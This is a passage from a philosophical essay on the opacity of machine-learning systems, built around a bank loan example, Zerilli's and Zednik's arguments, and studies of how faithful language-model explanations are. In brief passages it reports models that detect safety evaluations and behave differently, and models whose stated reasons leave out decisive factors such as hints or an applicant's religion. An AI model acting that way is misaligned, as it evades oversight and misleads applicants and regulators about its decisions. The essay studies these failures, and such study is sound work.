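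Deep opacity thus differs from standard opacity in what is hidden as well as in how much. An engineer who understood the credit network perfectly would still not know what else someone might later extract from its training data. A network trained on data about rocks may be impossible for anyone to understand, yet its data raise no question of privacy.

### Who meets which kind

The table below matches most of these kinds of opacity to the six roles at the bank. It shows who is likely to lack the relevant knowledge, whether or not they need it, assuming that the bank built its own neural network and treats the details as a trade secret.

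| Kind of opacity | Creator | Operator | Executor | Decision-subject | Data-subject | Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, shallow opacity | Rarely | Usually | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | Sometimes |
| Technical illiteracy | Rarely | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Sometimes |
| Scale and complexity, standard opacity | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually |
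| Functional opacity (the learned rule) | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Structural opacity (the code) | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Sometimes |
| Run opacity (one application) | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | Usually | Sometimes |
| Semantic opacity, what-opacity | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Link opacity | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually |
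| Deep opacity | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually |

Some of these entries are debatable. An examiner with legal powers can get past trade secrets, but one without those powers has no more access than a customer. The employee at the counter knows part of what happened in that run, because she knows what she typed in, but she doesn't know how the system processed it. The entries for creators also treat them as a group, since the bank's directors may be unable to read code but employ people who can.

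Opacity from secrecy or technical illiteracy mainly affects people outside the design team and can leave the creators unaffected. Opacity from scale affects the creators too. This division is less clear when a bank buys its system, because the supplier may keep the formula secret from the bank, which is also a creator if it owns the system.

Secrecy and illiteracy mostly affect people other than developers, and secrecy reliably spares the people who built the system. It is easiest to doubt that opacity troubles anyone but developers when one considers only scale, the kind developers complain about, and leaves out the other two. A sceptic can still argue that outsiders don't need the knowledge that secrecy and illiteracy deny them.

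Several of these causes often affect the same applicant. If a court makes the bank publish its network, she may be unable to read the code. If she hires an expert to read it, the expert may find a million weights but no explanation of the decision. Each cause is enough by itself to keep her from understanding the decision, so a cause can matter even if removing it alone leaves her as ignorant as before.

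### Whether secrecy and illiteracy are opacity at all

One might object that a formula is not opaque just because an applicant has not seen it, any more than a soft drink is opaque because its recipe is secret. She is simply ignorant of it. Philosophers became interested in opacity because computers seemed to have created a new problem, in which someone can have all the information and still not understand. Secrecy and illiteracy are old problems, and the remedies for them are disclosure and education.

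Several writers treat opacity caused by concealment or ignorance as a separate kind. Creel sets aside opacity that comes from concealment, or from sharing information with people who cannot understand it, and considers only what "vexes skilled and knowledgeable creators and users". Müller includes shallow opacity in his scheme but notes that it is not specific to AI. The Philosophical Disquisitions post describes intrinsic opacity, its name for Burrell's third form, as "not caused by ignorance or deception", which suggests that the other two forms are.

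There is also a practical argument for a narrow definition. If secrecy counts, any locked filing cabinet is opaque to most people, and an engineer can no longer tell from a complaint about an opaque system whether there is anything for her to fix.

Humphreys' definition, however, doesn't mention causes. Someone can fail to know a relevant element because it is secret, because it is written in code they can't read, or because there are too many elements to examine. Burrell's own description of opacity, which Müller quotes, starts from the recipient of a decision, who rarely has "any concrete sense of how or why" the system reached it. This description fits a refused applicant whatever the cause of her ignorance.

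Secrecy is older than computers, but that matters little to whether it counts as a form of opacity. According to a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), an opaque process can be computational, social or natural, and people's minds are often opaque to one another in the same sense. If that is right, opacity does not have to be specific to AI.

The causes also overlap. Mann and colleagues note that people can hide a simple fact by burying it in a vast quantity of other information, and that doing so on purpose is concealment. If a bank answers an applicant's request for reasons with four thousand pages of documentation, the applicant still doesn't learn the reasons, even though the bank has disclosed everything. The difference between illiteracy and scale is also partly one of degree. A regression with forty terms involves too much calculation for most customers to follow, just as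 a network with a million weights does for most engineers.

The broad use of the word seems better for asking whom opacity affects. Defining opacity as only what puzzles skilled people excludes most applicants from the start, and leads almost automatically to the conclusion that opacity is a problem for creators. The objection about the filing cabinet does show, though, that the word alone is not very informative. Complaints about opacity should name the cause, because an engineer can't overturn a trade secret, and a million weights would stay hard to understand whatever a judge ordered.

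### Opacity in whole institutions

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies Burrell's idea that different forms of opacity need different remedies to the institutions that govern AI. Burrell asks what could prevent harm from systems that classify and rank, while Rost examines when disclosure, the ordinary remedy for secrecy, lets an overseer do its job. Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI or similar technologies and identifies six forms of opacity.

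Proprietary opacity is what Burrell calls secrecy. Rost's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Any trained statistician could assess it if it were not protected as a trade secret, so compulsory disclosure would solve the problem.

Rost divides Burrell's opacity of scale in two. Complexity opacity arises when an institution has more to review than it can manage. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Its reviewers can assess each one, but the total number strains the agency. Epistemic opacity arises when overseers have no suitable way to verify what they oversee. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas a test of an AI model can show that it has a capability but never that it lacks one. Rost does not keep technical illiteracy as a separate form,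 but treats the gap between specialists and the institutions that review their work as part of both complexity and epistemic opacity.

The other three forms have no counterpart in Burrell. Regulatory opacity arises between a law and its application. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight, for example, and committees of engineers turn such requirements into technical standards without the political debate that produced the law. Adversarial opacity arises when a system detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Rost cites research in which advanced models identified safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy. Self-referential opacity arises when the same organisation writes the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, as AI companies do under their voluntary safety commitments.

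Rost puts a boundary before the last two forms, and the bank example shows why. If the regulator cannot see the bank's formula, showing it the formula helps. If the system scores the regulator's test applications more fairly than real ones, showing the regulator more test results makes matters worse, because the regulator will trust them. If the bank is its own regulator, there is nobody outside the bank to show anything to.

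However, that last case is hard to recognise as opacity. Rost concedes that the problem is not really that information fails to reach an overseer, since no outside overseer exists. The organisation may understand its system perfectly well, but nobody independent has the power to object. Calling this opacity makes a question about power look like a question about knowledge.

The evidence for the scheme is also thin. Rost rated all six arrangements alone, and the evidence for each form of opacity comes mainly from one of them. Rost orders the forms by how far the AI system's capabilities exceed those of its overseers, with secrecy at the low end, and proposes that a highly capable system whose opacity could be removed by disclosure would count against this order. Yet the companies at the high end also disclose only what they choose to, which looks a lot like proprietary opacity. Because Rost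 allows that an arrangement can have several forms of opacity at once, it is difficult to say what finding would refute the order.

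## The argument that people outside the design team need only ordinary reasons

A sceptic can accept that a bank's system is opaque to an applicant in several of these ways but deny that this keeps her from anything she needs. If a human loan officer refused her, she would get a sentence or two about her income, and nobody would examine the officer's brain. Zerilli and colleagues use this reasoning to argue against proposals that require much more of machines. They quote a UK House of Lords committee, which wrote in 2018 that no system should substantially affect someone's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks, and it thought regulators in safety-critical fields should be able to insist on more transparent systems even if these were less accurate.

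The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Human decisions depend on processes that even the person deciding cannot observe.
2. People accept the reasons that human decision-makers give all the same.
3. Those reasons serve practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do, and leave out the internal workings of the brain.
4. Automated systems can supply reasons of the same kind.
5. Decisions with the same stakes should meet the same standard of transparency, whoever or whatever makes them.
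6. Therefore people outside the design team need no more than such reasons from an automated system.

The conclusion goes a little further than Zerilli and colleagues do, since they never contrast a design team with everyone else. They mainly have in mind the people a system makes decisions about and the courts and agencies that review those decisions. They also note that an explanation can suit one audience and be totally inadequate for another.

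### Dennett's three stances

Zerilli and colleagues borrow their idea of an ordinary reason from Dennett, who distinguishes three ways of explaining what something does. From the physical stance, one explains the bank's computer by the currents in its chips. From the design stance, one explains how its parts work together, which for a neural network means describing its layers, weights and training. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent and explains its behaviour by what it believes and wants.

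People normally take the intentional stance towards each other. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, her friends will say that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A description of billions of neurons would not help them or Mary. Zerilli and colleagues treat beliefs and desires as a useful summary of whatever goes on in the brain, without claiming that they are ultimately real. They think that judges and officials explain their decisions in the same way as Mary, though the content differs.

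Such explanations are selective. Someone who asks why the bank refused her loan rather than approving it expects to hear the one or two factors that made the difference. Zerilli and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that a speaker should say no more than is necessary, and conclude that extra technical detail can make a decision less transparent to the person who receives it. Muralidharan and Savulescu similarly argue that revealing an algorithm's inner workings is not the best way to secure fair procedures or to let people contest decisions and plan around them.

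A reasons-level explanation names the factors behind a decision and their weight, without describing the internal workings. It is not obvious what such an explanation would be for a machine. Zerilli and colleagues suggest that in computers, elements of a high-level programming language will normally take the place of beliefs and desires. That suits a hand-written program but not a trained network, for which their case relies on explanations that people can extract from outside.

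### Reasons a machine could give

They take four styles of explanation from a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues, who illustrated them with a car insurer that sets premiums by predicting accidents.

| Style | What the driver learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How much each factor counted, and in which direction | Age and driving experience greatly lowered the predicted risk, and trips at night raised it |
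| Demographic | How often similar people got a given outcome | 31% of drivers aged 30 to 39 qualified for the cheapest tier |
| Case-based | What happened to a similar customer | Claire, 38, made a quarter of her trips at night and had one accident the following year |
| Sensitivity-based | What would have had to be different | With 10% or less of the driving at night, the driver would have qualified for the cheapest tier |

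The demographic and case-based styles are poor substitutes for reasons. The driver can't tell from the share of thirty-somethings who qualified whether age counted, or from Claire's accident which of her habits counted against him. Zerilli and colleagues themselves put more weight on the other two styles, and compare input influence to the reasons a judge gives for a finding of fact.

Sensitivity-based explanations are better known as counterfactual explanations. If f is the system and x is the driver's record, a counterfactual explanation describes another record x′ for which f(x′) differs from f(x). It is most useful when x′ is as close to x as possible. A driver who does 12% of his driving at night learns much more from hearing that he would have qualified at 10% than from hearing that he would have qualified if he never drove at all.

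Input influence takes more work to extract. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes a popular method called LIME, which changes the inputs slightly, records how the output responds, and fits a simple formula to the results. For records z close to the driver's own,

f(z) ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

where only a few of the b's differ from zero. The driver hears about these b's. They are not the network's own weights, of which there may be millions, and they may be different for the next driver. When Zerilli and colleagues recommend that systems divulge their "weights", they mean the weight of a factor in the decision, which is what a judge means by the word.

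### What the argument leaves room for

Zerilli and colleagues think a system should face scrutiny beyond having to give reasons. They describe two models of auditing. Performance-based auditing checks whether a decision-maker does the work properly, through independent reviews, annual reports and published reasons. Accreditation-based auditing checks only whether the decision-maker has the right credentials, such as a degree for a person or a certificate issued before purchase for a machine. They would use both models for parole decisions and medical screening, but think accreditation may be enough for a system that recommends films.

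They also favour a legal right to an explanation, and they allow a double standard in one situation. If machines became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people, regulators would probably be justified in holding them to that higher level, since there would be little point in using machines that were no better. They do not extend this to explanations because, to their knowledge, nobody had yet argued that machines have a greater potential for transparency than people do, although somebody made that argument soon afterwards.

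### Whether people know their own reasons

Much evidence supports the claim that human decisions are opaque even to the people who make them. Zerilli and colleagues cite research in which prejudicial publicity affected judges about as much as jurors, and a researcher's observation that a well-groomed applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than a dishevelled one. Few credit checkers would give grooming as their reason. Peters describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most did not notice the switch, and they sincerely explained why they had chosen that face.

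More recent evidence suggests that people have better insight into their own choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation (1 would be perfect agreement) was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy judged the weights less accurately than the participant did. Participants were less accurate at reporting which mental shortcuts they had used.

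The conditions were favourable, because the attributes were set out in a list and nobody had a motive to hide anything. A loan officer, by contrast, may be swayed by something that isn't on the form, such as an applicant's haircut. Still, the results suggest that people are often right about which factors moved them, even though they know nothing about the neurons involved. This helps the sceptic in one way, since it supports the idea that an explanation that gives reasons can be true without mentioning internal workings. But it also raises the standard that a machine's reasons have to meet, because if people are often right about their reasons, those reasons are not just stories made up afterwards.

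People may be so ready to accept human reasons because they overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested for this overestimation in *The Human Black-Box*. In three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm makes a certain judgment. Half first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to make people realize how little they know.

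| Judgment | Human, not yet explained | Algorithm, not yet explained | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that a defendant reoffends | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Quality of a video interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from an MRI scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Participants initially felt they understood the human much better than the algorithm, but most of that difference disappeared among those who had to explain how the decision was made. The proposed explanation is that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that other humans do the same. In a further experiment, some participants were asked to describe how they differed from a radiologist. Among them, the sense of understanding the radiologist fell by 0.36 points after explaining, compared with 1.06 points among the others. This drop,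 which measures the illusion of understanding, was about the same in both groups for the algorithm.

Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that it may be impractical, and perhaps bad for society, to hold algorithms to stricter standards than less accurate people whom we only think we understand. A summary in The Psychologist points out that this conclusion depends heavily on the algorithms really being more accurate.

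The experiments also weaken the sceptic's argument. If people accept human reasons partly because of an illusion, their acceptance is weak evidence that such reasons are good enough. One could equally conclude that judges and recruiters should explain themselves better. Zerilli and colleagues need the stronger claim that people are right to accept ordinary reasons. They argue that such reasons are useful and generally sufficient for most decisions, which is plausible in the example of Mary's Saturday night but less obvious for a sentencing hearing.

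### When the design is the explanation

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give an example in which an intentional explanation is not sufficient. On Lion Air Flight 610, a sensor on a Boeing 737 Max sent a wrong signal about the aircraft's angle. An automatic stability system pushed the nose down, and 189 people died. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That explanation is true, but it leaves out the most important fact, that the designers had let the system depend heavily on a single sensor.

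Zerilli and colleagues could reply that they were writing about decisions such as bail and loans, where officials already give reasons, and not about faulty machinery. But credit systems can be faulty too. If a program reads an empty income field as zero, the bank will tell the applicant that it refused her because of her low income, which accurately describes how the system treated her. Someone has to look at how the program reads the form to discover what went wrong. That person might be one of the bank's engineers, but could also be an outside investigator, as after an air crash.

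Günther and Kasirzadeh also conclude that important decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made. An algorithm's design is usually easier to examine and change than a brain's, which makes people more responsible for what algorithms decide than for what other people decide. People should therefore demand more from algorithms by default, although other considerations, such as the benefits of a powerful but opaque system, can override this. This is the argument from greater potential for transparency that Zerilli and colleagues had not come across.

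The strength of this argument depends on what "transparent" means. Access to a network's design doesn't guarantee an explanation, but it allows tests that would be impossible on a person. A bank can run the same application a thousand times, changing only the surname, but it can't ask a loan officer to forget the case and decide it again. Zerilli and colleagues are right that a mass of technical detail would not help an applicant. This is no reason to withhold the detail from an investigator, since the bank can give each of them the information they can use.

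### Whether machines should meet the same standard

Hill accepts for the sake of argument that opaque AI is as transparent as people are, but denies that it should therefore face the same demands. On this view, it matters what the hidden processes are. Those in humans evolved slowly in similar environments, and we have long experience of them. They are fairly stable, uniform and safe. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue whatever goals their makers set. In an example Hill borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI fulfils its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, a decision that nothing hidden in a human official's mind would lead to. Hill also worries that AI will produce new forms of discrimination that nobody knows to look for, whereas people continue to be racist in predictable ways.

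Zerilli and colleagues could accept much of this, because they tie the standard of transparency to the stakes of a decision, and a process that can produce more dangerous surprises raises the stakes. Hill denies that there is any double standard, because a new kind of human with equally strange and unstable motives would have to meet the same stricter demand. They disagree about the facts, which probably vary from system to system. For example, a credit model that outputs a single number will not take drastic action in pursuit of a strange goal, but it may well penalise a group of people that has no name.

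It is also unclear whom Hill's stricter standard would help. An applicant can do very little about an unstable process even if someone describes it to her. The system's creators and examiners are the people who could act on the information.

Peters objects that the comparison between human and machine reasons overlooks what people do after giving a reason. A recruiter who says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience has made a commitment. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she has a motive to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave. This process, which philosophers call mindshaping, can make a reason a reliable guide to future decisions even if it was wrong about the original one. Follow-ups to the photograph experiment support this, since participants who chose again later tended to pick the face they had been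 tricked into defending. In a similar study of political opinions, the changed attitudes lasted at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons for them.

A separate program such as LIME has no such effect on the system it explains. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity. Age correlates with ethnicity in the records, so the explanation program wrongly reports that age was the reason. The error remains until somebody notices it, because nothing makes the system start using age.

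This difference is real, but it is less help to someone who has already received a decision. Suppose the recruiter rejected a candidate because of his accent but sincerely blamed his lack of experience. She may apply the experience rule more consistently afterwards, but the candidate still has a false reason and may waste a year gaining experience. Peters also admits that no study had compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. An organisation can also make commitments that its software cannot. If a bank tells an applicant that income was decisive, a regulator can hold the bank to that explanation and make it correct a model that behaves differently.

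Language models complicate the contrast further because many write out their reasoning before they answer, and each word they write affects the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking a model to explain its prediction may influence the decision itself. In this respect, a language model is more like the recruiter than LIME is. But the reasons a model gives one applicant don't constrain how it assesses the next unless someone records them and feeds them back in.

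### Whether the machine's reasons are true

Everything so far assumes that machines can supply reasons of the human kind. Günther and Kasirzadeh doubt this for some networks. They imagine an image classifier with 1,200 inputs, each the colour of a pixel, in which a decisive internal feature is

x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ / x₂³

Nobody can say what the classifier would have to "believe" for this quantity to matter. Dennett allows intentional explanations only where they reliably predict behaviour, and there may be no such explanation here. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a system a proper black box, and argue that people have to explain its design instead.

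However, the formula above already describes the design and explains nothing to anyone. If no better explanation is available, the natural conclusion is that nobody should use the system for decisions that people are entitled to understand. The example is also less worrying for loans than for images, because an applicant understands income and missed payments even without understanding the features that a network builds from them.

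In a later article, which Peters quotes, Zerilli proposes that a machine's reasons are good enough if they let people predict its outputs much better than chance, and at least as well as human decision-makers' reasons let people predict theirs. Researchers have since tested language models in roughly this way. Unlike the networks that Zerilli and colleagues had in mind, whose reasons LIME extracts from outside, language models state their own reasons in fluent English. Fluency is an advantage, but it can also make a wrong explanation persuasive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which persuade people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. It adds that different ways of measuring faithfulness can lead to different conclusions.

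Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, come closest to Zerilli's test. They gave 18 language models questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign, and asked each model to explain its answer. Other models then had to predict how it would answer a similar question, with and without seeing the explanation. If A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

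(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

so an explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 79% would score 0.3, having removed three-tenths of the errors. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Their explanations therefore contained real information, but most of the errors remained.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, with the explanation that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

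Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These substitutes scored between 0.28 and 0.33, slightly below the originals' 0.30 to 0.36. They stress the difference as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves, but the similarity shows that most of the benefit came from the kind of explanation any competent observer could have made up. This fits Dennett's view that an intentional explanation is good if it predicts, wherever it comes from.

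Models can be compared more directly with people on how well they report the weight they give each factor. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary characters, each with random preferences about five attributes of some product. The training data showed only the choices. When the researchers asked how much each attribute counted, the models' answers correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 and 0.50. Further training on accurate reports about other characters raised this to about 0.75. That is similar to the human results for homes and films, although the experiments differ too much for a strict ranking. A bank's model would have this training only if someone deliberately provided it, so the result shows what is possible rather than what an applicant can expect.

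Models do worse at stating counterfactuals. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that when leading models were asked for a change that would have altered their answer, they nearly always named one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. An applicant might hear that she would have got the loan with an income of £90,000 when £41,000 would have been enough. The statement is true, but could make her give up. Asking for the smallest change does not reliably fix this, because the researchers found a trade-off between naming a small change and naming one that works. A bank can avoid the problem by rescoring her application with different incomes instead of asking the model.

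Mayne and colleagues measure how well reasons predict on average, but an applicant may care more about whether the reasons omit something decisive. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a remark that the user favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers, which are usually all that an outsider sees.

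*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. When the researchers sampled one small model's reasoning 16 times instead of once, the chance that at least one sample was faithful rose to nearly 90% for a hint attributed to a professor. Repeated sampling made little difference for hints hidden in the formatting or metadata. Zerilli and colleagues would add that ordinary human reasons are also incomplete, and that this makes them better. But a selective explanation is supposed to keep the factors that made the difference and drop the rest.

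Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for decisive factors that models don't mention when they assess loan applications. They made two versions of each of 2,500 synthetic applications, changing only one detail, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing. They counted a factor as an unstated influence if it had a statistically significant effect on approvals and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. All seven models they tested date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

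At least one such influence affected every model's loan decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Gemma 3 27B approved applications 4.8 points more often when they suggested good English, and 4.4 points more often when the tone was formal. Other language models wrote the altered applications and may have changed more than intended, and some of the factors may be legitimate.

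The rejected applicant in that pair received just what the sceptic recommends, a short explanation about money that cited a true fact from the file. A human officer might have given the same explanation even if the deciding factor was dislike of the applicant's clothes. But if officers also hide decisive factors in this way, that is a reason to test officers, not to trust either kind of explanation.

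Arcuschin and colleagues found this out by changing the inputs and counting the decisions. Zerilli and colleagues are therefore right that people can learn important things about a system without examining its internal workings, and their performance-based audits could include such a test. But the applicant could not have run it, having only one application and one letter of refusal.

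## The argument from the diversity of stakeholders

An applicant with one letter of refusal cannot find out whether her religion or birthplace changed the result. A regulator who can rerun thousands of applications might. Neither would get much from a list of the network's weights, yet they need different information, and Zednik builds a reply to the sceptics on differences of this kind. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

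1. Every kind of stakeholder has a role to perform around the system.
2. Performing a role takes a particular kind of knowledge about the system, which differs from one role to the next.
3. Opacity is a lack of that knowledge.
4. Therefore opacity prevents every kind of stakeholder from performing their role, and not only creators.

Zednik's first draft, from March 2019, only stated the conclusion and illustrated it with the example of a bank. A July revision added the premise about knowledge, which makes it easier to see where the argument might fail.

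The third premise defines opacity as a lack of the knowledge that a role requires, so the conclusion is nearly true by definition. The argument's interest depends on the claim that employees, applicants and regulators actually lack this knowledge, which is not true by definition.

### What goes wrong at the bank

Zednik supports the argument with one case for each role. In one, the counter employee enters dates of birth backwards. In another, the back-office colleague can't interpret a score of 0.794. An applicant who can't find out which factors contributed to a decision may be unable to use a right to explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. An earlier applicant who can't find out which of her data the bank used for training can't exercise her right to that information.

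Opacity can prevent examiners, such as regulators and lawyers, from detecting discrimination. Suppose the bank's system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with a high risk of default. Examiners can't penalise the bank for this unless they discover it. If they do, the bank's engineers have to correct the system, and they will struggle to do so efficiently unless they know which internal variables connect birthplace to the score.

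All these cases describe what would go wrong if someone did not know a certain fact, but Zednik offers no evidence of how many people are in that position. Between the March and July drafts, Zednik also softened the claim that applicants "cannot" exercise their right to explanation to "might not be able to", and added a reference to lawyers who doubt that the GDPR contains such a right.

### Four questions about a system

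To generalize about what each role needs to know, Zednik borrows from David Marr, a neuroscientist whose 1982 book on vision influenced how cognitive scientists think about explanation. Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system does and why, the algorithmic level covers how it does it, and the implementational level covers where in the hardware it happens.

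Marr used a supermarket cash register as an illustration. The register adds up prices because a customer owes their sum. It might add them digit by digit, carrying the tens, and it does so in particular gears or chips. A cashier can work all day knowing only what the register does, but someone who repairs it also needs to know why, how and where it does it.

Let f be the function that a machine-learning system uses to turn inputs into outputs. A complete answer to the "what" question would give the value of f for every possible application. Answering the "why" question requires showing that f corresponds to f′, a regularity in the world such as the relation between people's incomes and whether they repay. Zednik assigns the questions to the six roles as follows.

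| Question | What the answer describes at the bank | Who mainly asks it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Which score each combination of inputs produces | Operators |
| Why does it do that? | Which facts about applicants, and which regularities among past borrowers, lie behind the scores | Executors, examiners, decision-subjects, data-subjects |
| How does it do it? | The steps and internal categories between application and score | Creators |
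| Where does it do it? | The hardware, and the country it is in | Creators, and sometimes examiners, decision-subjects and data-subjects |

Zednik gives the example of a network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. The photographs of friendly tanks all came from sunny days and those of enemy tanks from cloudy days, so the network sorted them correctly based on the weather. The story is probably apocryphal, as Zednik notes, but it shows how the first two questions differ. A list of inputs and outputs would have shown no errors, but a heatmap, which highlights the pixels most responsible for the output, would have picked out the clouds. An officer deciding whether to fire, a war crimes investigator and the tank crews would all have good reason to want that heatmap, without needing the network's weights.

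Creators ask how a system works because they want to change it. Zednik describes an experiment by David Bau and colleagues on a network that generates pictures of churches. They found the units that corresponded to trees, switched them off, and got pictures with the trees missing but otherwise as good as before. An applicant can't do this kind of thing to a bank's network. She can only change what goes on her form, so she needs to know how that affects her score.

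Zednik argues that opacity affects everybody, but also concludes that most people other than creators can get what they need without "looking inside" the system. They mainly ask why-questions, which people answer by "looking out" at the environment in which the system learned and operates. Answering how- and where-questions requires looking inside. Zednik also thinks there is a good reason for the GDPR to go no further than why-questions, because an applicant's personal data belong to her, while the structures and processes that the bank's system uses to handle them belong to the company that provides it.

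The questions do not match the roles as neatly as they do in the table, partly because "why" covers at least two different questions. The back-office employee needs to know what 0.794 means, which she can look up in a manual. The examiner needs to know whether the system used the applicant's birthplace to arrive at 0.794, which is much harder to find out. Zednik is also inconsistent about examiners, assigning them why-questions in the main discussion but how-questions in the conclusion.

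Some people other than a system's creators also have reason to ask how it works. Someone who once applied to a bank for a loan may want it to delete her data and wonder whether that would affect its system. According to Tomsett and colleagues, the answer depends on the type of model. Deleting her record does not change a neural network's weights until somebody retrains it, but it immediately affects a nearest-neighbour model, which compares each new case directly with stored ones. Zednik illustrates a how-question for creators with an imagined loan system that has formed an internal category roughly equivalent to "foolhardy" and puts a former victim of a Ponzi scheme in it. But the victim would surely like to know about that category too, because she could object that being defrauded did not make her reckless.

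### A refusal at 0.794

Applicants and examiners need different information even about a system that is simple enough to print on a postcard. Suppose a bank calculates risk with this invented formula:

Risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 3.05 + 0.8B − 0.1I

B is 1 for someone born abroad and 0 for anyone else, and I is annual income in thousands of pounds. The bank refuses every application with a risk above 0.7.

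An applicant born abroad earns £25,000. For her, z = 3.05 + 0.8 − 2.5 = 1.35, which gives a risk of 0.794, and the bank refuses the loan. The cut-off risk of 0.7 corresponds to z = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847. Setting 3.85 − 0.1I equal to 0.847 gives an income of about £30,030, which the bank correctly tells her would have been enough.

| | Born abroad | Born in the country |
|---|---|---|
| z at an income of £25,000 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
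| Risk | 0.794 | 0.634 |
| Decision | Refused | Accepted |
| Lowest income that is enough | About £30,030 | About £22,030 |

The same person born in the country would have got the loan with £2,970 of income to spare. Being born abroad raises the income an applicant needs by exactly £8,000 (0.8 / 0.1 = 8, in thousands of pounds). Anyone born abroad whose income lies between the two thresholds is refused a loan that an otherwise identical native would get.

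The letter is useful to the applicant if she wants to borrow, because she now knows she can reapply and succeed once she earns about £5,000 more. But she may never learn that her neighbour needed only £22,030. The examiner needs to compare the two columns, and a copy of her letter would not help with that. Even ten thousand such letters, each with a true income threshold, would help little unless they also gave the applicants' birthplaces.

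The bank's engineers can read the 0.8 off the formula, and nothing about the system puzzles them. The examiner therefore has a difficulty that the engineers don't, and it would remain even if engineers solved every problem they have with neural networks. This supports Zednik's claim that opacity can hinder people other than creators.

A sceptic can point out that the examiner doesn't need to look inside the system either, because she could enter the application twice with different birthplaces and compare the scores. The bank could also have sent a different kind of letter. One that listed the influence of each factor would have mentioned birthplace, and "you would have got the loan if you had been born here" is just as true as the statement about income. Both are ordinary reasons of the sort that Zerilli and colleagues recommend. But the bank has a respectable motive for citing income, because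 the applicant can do something about her income but not her birthplace. The more the bank tries to give applicants advice they can act on, the less likely its letters are to reveal discrimination.

Even the longer letter is inadequate if the example changes slightly. Suppose the bank deletes B and retrains the system, which now adds 0.8 for anyone who had no credit record in the country before the age of 21. Most people who immigrated as adults have no such record. A complete list of factors and weights no longer includes birthplace, and testers have no birthplace field to change. The engineers may not realise what effect the new factor has. The examiner has to compare outcomes for people born abroad with outcomes for everyone else, using data on birthplace that the bank may not have collected.

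The example also shows a limit of Zednik's account of why-questions. A weight of 0.8 multiplies the estimated odds of default by e⁰·⁸, or about 2.2. Suppose past borrowers born abroad did have 2.2 times the odds of defaulting of other borrowers with the same income. Then f corresponds to f′, and the system is doing what its designers meant it to do. The examiner may still conclude that the bank is discriminating illegally. To decide whether it is, she needs to know what the law forbids as well as what the system has learned.

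### Whether the role requires the knowledge

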